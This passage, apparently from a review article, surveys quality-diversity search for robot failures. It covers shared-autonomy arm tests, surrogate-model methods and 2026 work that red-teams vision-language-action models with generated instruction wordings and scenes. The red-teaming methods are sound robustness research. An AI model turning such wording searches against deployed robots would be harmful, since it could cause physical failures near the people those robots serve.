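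Among scenarios without a collision, the average time was 7.95 seconds for blending and 6.70 seconds for hindsight optimization. These averages describe the slow scenarios that the search kept in its archive, not ordinary use. Blending was slower partly because opposing commands left only a small velocity when averaged. The simulated person's commands were also often weaker than the robot's, so averaging the two slowed the arm down. Blending also took longer in the earlier experiments on people.

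Hindsight optimization also timed out in some runs of this test. When the bottle stood exactly behind the sphere, the arm sometimes swung back and forth between moving into a grasping position and moving away from the sphere. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had added a command that pushes the hand away whenever it touches the sphere, so this fault probably comes more from their handling of obstacles than from the algorithm.

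### From the simulated user to real people

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm, with a person at the joystick, and recorded them on video. The video shows that the stuck arm is not merely a quirk of the simulation software, but nobody measured how often a user just trying to get a bottle would steer in a way that causes the failure. Bhatt and colleagues later also reproduced failures from their own searches in real interactions.

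The simulated user makes the arm more likely to get stuck than many real users would. The simulated user's command weakens as the hand approaches each waypoint, which is when the assistance can cancel it. The command grows again if the robot drags the hand away from the waypoint, but not if the hand stays still. A real person who sees the arm stop at the wrong bottle will probably push harder, which frees the arm, so the failure would be a few seconds of annoyance and effort rather than a timeout. But the people who most need an assistive arm may find it hard to keep a joystick pushed all the way, and no one tested the scenarios with them.

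An earlier experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa gives some idea of how a robot with the wrong goal affects real users. Eight students guided a robot by moving their own arms, with instructions to reach for the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks, the robot headed for whichever object was closest to the user's current position, which at first was the wrong one. Those tasks took 30.1 seconds longer than the ones in which it headed for the right object, although the average task took only about 28 seconds. When the robot was wrong, timid blending did significantly better than aggressive blending. Participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake.

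This case closely resembles the column of bottles, and in both the robot's confidence rises as the user gets nearer to an object. But the experimenters made the robot err on purpose, so the study shows how serious such an error is, not how common it is.

Real people are also less predictable than the simulated user. In the archive, a failure that depends on one exact sequence of inputs counts as much as one that would still occur after small changes. For a partly random user, Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention estimating a scenario's score partly from the results of similar scenarios, which takes less computation than averaging many repeated runs. For realism, they borrow an idea from human training, where researchers have asked people to tell generated scenarios from human-written ones. The user study they propose on the failure layouts would be a more direct check. With the bottles in a column,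 it could show how many participants get stuck at the front one and how long they take to break free.

### A failure that no measure described

Fontaine and Nikolaidis found these failures in archives that had a measure for the distance between the bottles but none for their alignment. The search found the column of bottles because it produced long times, and the cause became clear only when someone replayed the elite and looked at the table.

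The heat map's colours show that the robot sometimes fails with a nearly perfect user, but they don't show why. A designer who looked only at the colours might conclude that the bottles were too close together, but spacing them a little further apart in a column might not help.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis call defining the space of measures well an important challenge, but the only remedy they discuss concerns the range of a measure, not which measures to use. A designer could work in rounds, replaying the scenarios from one search and adding a measure for whatever seems to matter. For the column, that measure might be the angle between the directions from the robot's hand to the two bottles. A second search over this angle and the amount of noise could then show how far out of line the bottles must be before the robot gets past the front one. But the designer would have to recognise the pattern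 from the first round's results, which include only one scenario per cell.

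## How later work extended the search to longer tasks

A joystick reach ends within 10 seconds, so a computer can simulate thousands of them in an hour. Many tasks that robots might do with people take much longer. Bhatt and colleagues, including Fontaine and Nikolaidis, turned to a task in which each simulation takes a couple of minutes, so running 10,000 of them one after another would take about two weeks.

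In this task, a person and a robot arm share an L-shaped table with three boxes on it. The person sticks a label on each box and the robot stamps it, but they can't work on the same box at once. Each label belongs to a particular box, so once the simulated person picks up a label, they head for that box whatever the robot does. The robot can change course because its stamp works on any box. It watches the person's hand, estimates which box they are heading for, and goes to a different one, using a form of hindsight optimization that avoids the person's goal instead of helping to reach it. The search varies the positions of the three boxes, and the score is the time until both have finished, up to 100 seconds.

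### Predicting outcomes to save simulations

To reduce the number of simulations, Bhatt and colleagues trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a scenario's outcome from the numbers that describe it. The network needs varied examples to learn from, and a quality-diversity search produces them, so the team alternated between training the network and running the search.

The network first predicts where the person and the robot will spend their time, as two 32-by-32 grid maps of the table. It then uses these maps and the positions of the boxes to predict the completion time and the measures. A quality-diversity search uses these predictions, which take almost no compute, to fill a provisional archive.

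The search can place boxes off the table or inside one another, so a repair program moves them to the closest physically possible arrangement. The search also lowers a scenario's score in proportion to how much repair it needs. Without this penalty, none of the runs with a surrogate model finished, because the search moved to extreme positions where the model's predictions were meaningless.

Finally, the program simulates some of the repaired scenarios, stores the results in the real archive and retrains the network on them. It then discards the provisional archive and starts the cycle again. Only simulated scenarios enter the real archive, so a wrong prediction can waste a simulation but cannot add a false failure to the archive.

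Only 2–4% of scenarios landed in the cell the network had predicted, and the average miss was between 6 and 11 cells. These errors are less harmful than they might seem, because scenarios that miss their predicted cells still end up spread over the archive.

The search on the predictions uses CMA-MAE, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis developed to cope with regions where every scenario times out. CMA-MAE gives each cell a threshold *t*, which starts at 0. A scenario with score *f* counts as an improvement of *f* − *t*, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards the score:

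$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f$$

With α = 0.1, the first 10-second timeout in a cell counts as an improvement of 10 and raises the threshold to 1. The next counts as 9 and the one after that as 8.1, whereas under CMA-ME the second would count as zero. Timeouts in rarely visited cells therefore count for more, which gives the search a direction even where all scores are the same.

Bhatt and colleagues call this combination SAS, for surrogate assisted scenario generation. Their other version, DSAS, also uses gradients (the D stands for "differentiable"). With a neural network, unlike a robot simulator, one can calculate how a small change in each input would change the prediction, for example whether moving a bottle slightly to the left would make the robot slower. DSAS changes a scenario θ along these gradients:

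$$\theta' = \theta + c_0\nabla f + c_1\nabla m_1 + c_2\nabla m_2$$

Here *f* is the predicted time, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the predicted measures. The algorithm searches only for good values of the three coefficients, however many numbers describe the scenario. A large $c_0$ mainly makes the scenario slower, and a large $c_1$ mainly shifts it along the first measure.

### How much the surrogate model helped

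Bhatt and colleagues gave each algorithm 10,000 simulations on the earlier joystick task and on the labelling task. For labelling, they used two archives. One sorted scenarios by the smallest distance between boxes and the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong box. The other sorted them by the length of the robot's path and the total waiting time. In a further test with the distance archive, the search could also vary the simulated person's speed and rationality. The table gives the average QD-scores.

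| Algorithm | Joystick | Labelling: distance, wrong guess | Labelling: path, waiting | Labelling: distance, wrong guess, varied person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 | 106,573 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 | 120,790 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 | 120,687 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 | 81,006 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 | 65,514 |

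The joystick archive has 2,500 cells and a limit of 10 seconds, so the highest possible score is 25,000. DSAS reached 86% of that and MAP-Elites 47%. But CMA-MAE alone scored 17,972, achieving about two thirds of SAS's gain over MAP-Elites without a surrogate model.

The results for labelling are mixed. In the archive for path length and waiting time, neither surrogate method was significantly better than MAP-Elites, probably because small random shifts of the boxes already produce many different path lengths. When the search could also vary the person, CMA-MAE did as well as SAS and better than DSAS. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that a change in the person's speed or rationality alters the whole interaction so much that the network predicts it poorly. If so, surrogate models may help least with more realistic simulated people, even though reducing the computation needed for testing would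 be especially useful there.

Gradients did not help consistently either. DSAS beat SAS on the joystick task but did worse in the distance archive, and the two did not differ significantly in the path archive.

The surrogate methods needed fewer simulations, but they saved computing time only on the labelling task, where each simulation takes a long time. On the joystick task, training the network and searching its predictions took so long that these methods needed more time than the others to reach the same score.

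QD-scores from different experiments are not comparable. DSAS's score of 41,250 when Bhatt and colleagues tested policy blending on the joystick task was high mainly because they had raised the time limit to 20 seconds. Even on nominally the same grid, random search scored 7,782 in the 2021 paper and 9,647 here, so seemingly minor details of the set-up affect the score.

### A region that had looked safe

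The location of the new failures matters more than the scores. SAS and DSAS found failures with the bottles far apart and an almost perfect user, where MAP-Elites had found none. A designer who had seen only the MAP-Elites heat map could reasonably have told users to keep their bottles well apart and expected no further failures.

The robot and the simulated person were the same in both cases, so the region had looked safe only because MAP-Elites had searched it poorly. SAS and DSAS could also have missed failures in any region where they found none. Bhatt and colleagues do not explain what causes the new failures.

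In his 2024 overview, Nikolaidis describes an archive of the joystick task with no timeouts when the objects are more than a certain distance apart. He explains that the robot can then infer the goal however noisy the inputs are. He doesn't give the distance, so the objects in the 2023 failures may have been closer together than that. His explanation is plausible, but it covers only failures of inference. The labelling task showed that an arm can also be slow for other reasons.

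### Failures on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues re-enacted four of the labelling scenarios with a real Kinova arm. A person copied the simulated human's movements while a depth camera tracked their hand.

In one scenario, the person has labelled box 1 and the robot has stamped box 3. The robot still has to stamp boxes 1 and 2, and box 2 is closer. Its best choice is box 2 if the person is heading for box 1 or box 3, and box 1 if the person is heading for box 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot considers all three destinations equally likely. Box 2 then gets two thirds of the weight, so the robot sets off towards it. The person is going there too, and by the time the robot infers this, it must travel back to box 1. Part of the problem seems to be that the robot still treats box 1 as a possible destination even though the person has already labelled it. If the robot ruled that box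 out, the two remaining destinations would be equally likely.

In another scenario, the robot was slow even though it never gave a wrong box a probability above 0.3. Its straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to hitting itself or to the limits of its joints, so it had to stop and plan a new route. The delay came from the layout and the robot's body, much like the accident in Nikolaidis's imaginary kitchen, and better inference would not have prevented it.

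The search also found bugs in the researchers' own software. Small errors in the file that describes the robot's body kept the simulated arm from reaching some places that the real one can. A search for delays will find faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the robot, which is a good reason to check failures on real hardware before redesigning anything.

Bhatt and colleagues also reversed the score to look for layouts that work well. In one layout, the boxes were far apart, so the robot could easily tell where the person was going, and the task took 38 seconds. In another, the boxes were close together and the task took only 31 seconds, even though the robot at one point gave a wrong box a probability of 0.8. A wrong guess wastes little time when the next box is beside it. In the joystick task, close objects were a main cause of failure, so a spacing rule learned on one task can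 be wrong on another.

They did not run a user study, partly because the robot's algorithms usually work well, so people using it freely would seldom run into a failure. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 interactions (an invented rate), a study with 20 people making 10 attempts each has only about an 18% chance of producing at least one. A study could also be unsafe, since a robot that behaves unexpectedly near people could hurt someone.

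The argument from rarity holds when people use the system freely, but it is weaker against the kind of study Fontaine and Nikolaidis proposed in 2021. If the experimenters set up the layout in which a failure occurred, only the person's behaviour is left to chance, and far fewer participants might be enough. The re-enactments show that the failures happen if a person moves in a certain way, but not how many people would move that way.

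### The general programme

In the overview, Nikolaidis treats the joystick and labelling tasks as examples of one general procedure: sample the numbers that describe a scenario, build the scenario, evaluate it and update the archive. Each step can be improved separately. To build more realistic scenes, for instance, his group trained generative models on human-made layouts and searched over the models' inputs. They steered the search for levels of the video game *Mario* towards playable ones by scoring how much of each level a software player could complete. For kitchens in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, they left the search unconstrained and repaired invalid layouts afterwards.

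Nikolaidis acknowledges a limitation: the number of archive cells grows exponentially with the number of measures, so five measures with 25 intervals each would need almost 10 million cells. He also wants more realistic simulated people, and mentions learned models of human strategies as one way to get them.

Nikolaidis writes that the ultimate purpose of finding failures is to make robots more robust. In earlier work, a person did this by reading the results and fixing the code, as with the cost function of hindsight optimization. He suggested that an archive of failures could also serve as training data, and his laboratory tried this in 2026.

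### Robots that follow written instructions

The robots in the 2026 studies run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The person gives the robot an instruction instead of steering it with a joystick, and a harmless change of wording can make the robot fail.

Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched over the wording of robot instructions in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*. Their archive has only eight cells, one for each style of instruction, such as slang, needless adverbs or step-by-step directions. A language model rewrites an instruction from the archive in a chosen style, the robot tries the new instruction several times in simulation, and another language model decides which style it actually fits. If the robot succeeds with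 probability *p*, the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the robot fails half the time. An instruction that always fails scores zero, because it may just describe the task badly.

On one set of simulated tasks, the quality-diversity method filled 97% of the cells. Plain rephrasing filled 36%, and an earlier method that looks for failures without aiming at particular styles filled 33%. This comparison favors the quality-diversity method, because the same eight styles guided its search and defined the result. Retraining is a more useful test. Srikanth and colleagues attached the method's wordings to existing demonstrations and retrained the model OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate on new wordings from the same method rose from 64% to 89%. Across all the wordings they tested, it rose from 77% to 82%, but retraining on the earlier method's wordings raised it to 87%. For another model, π0.5,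 all three sources of wordings worked about equally well, and for a third, GR00T N1.6, the quality-diversity wordings worked best.

A real robot arm pushed a Coke can in 9 of 10 attempts when given the original instruction. With four generated wordings of the instruction, it succeeded 0, 8, 5 and 10 times out of 10, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 in simulation. After retraining on other generated wordings, it succeeded 7 times out of 10 with the wording that had failed every time. These samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement that large.

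Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, kept the instruction fixed and varied the surroundings. They described each scene by 25 numbers for the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours, and searched with CMA-MAE. Each method had 3,200 simulated attempts, four per scene. π0.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts on the standard tasks but only 38% in difficult scenes from the search that the researchers had set aside for testing. After training on its own successes in other such scenes, it succeeded in 82% of attempts in the test scenes and 96% on the standard tasks. A weaker model, π0-FAST, improved only from 55% to 56% in the difficult scenes and got worse on the standard tasks.

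Zhao and colleagues also changed what the archive measures. They recorded the activity inside the model at the start of each attempt and compressed it to two numbers, instead of choosing quantities such as distance. Scenes that produce different activity in the model then fall into different cells. This partly solves the problem with the column of bottles, where the designers had no measure for what mattered. However, the new axes have no obvious meaning to a person, and the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

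Both studies look for scenarios in which the robot sometimes succeeds, because those are useful for training. Their archives therefore represent the worst failures poorly. Neither study varies the person and the surroundings together, which was the distinguishing feature of the original proposal. Either search would miss a wording that is harmless in one kitchen but causes a failure in another.

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), from outside Nikolaidis's laboratory, tested four models on picking up objects in simulation. Its method also learns from earlier tests to predict which new ones will fail, though it is not a quality-diversity algorithm. In 200 tests of GR00T N1.6, the robot failed in 36% of random scenes, 37% of scenes chosen only to be as different as possible from earlier ones, and 65% of scenes chosen with the predictor. These results support the use of surrogate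 models and suggest that variety by itself does little to find failures. The 65% reflects how well the method picks hard scenes, so it is not a good estimate of how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

### More realistic people

Other researchers have worked on the simulated people. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, used a quality-diversity search to test self-driving cars, starting from recorded traffic. They changed the steering and acceleration of one nearby car and looked for collisions at different angles and times. Fixed limits on these changes kept the simulated driver close to what the real one did. A similar test of shared autonomy would need recordings of people using assistive arms.

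Language models offer another approach. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a system in which a model analyzes a workplace, generates a realistic situation, gives the simulated people tasks and turns those tasks into walking paths. Results from the simulation, such as how close the robot came to a person, guide the next attempt. Srikanth and colleagues also mention their earlier method, PLAN-QD, which searches for prompts that make language-model teammates cooperate in different ways. Such simulated people can have reasons for their actions, which a list of sideways shifts cannot express, though a plausible reason doesn't guarantee that real people behave that way.

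No real users caused the generated failures while using a robot freely in any of these studies. Zhao and colleagues ran tests on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task, but without users. Srikanth and colleagues recruited 40 people to write and judge instructions. The participants saw before-and-after pictures of a task, wrote one natural instruction and one meant to confuse the robot, and then ranked three machine-written instructions by how human they sounded. The quality-diversity instructions ranked best, averaging 1.67 against 2.10 for plain rephrasing, although the two did not differ significantly on a seven-point scale. The exercise resembles the realism check that Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested in 2021. The reported success rates cover only the original and machine-written instructions, so they don't show how well the robot would have followed the participants' instructions.
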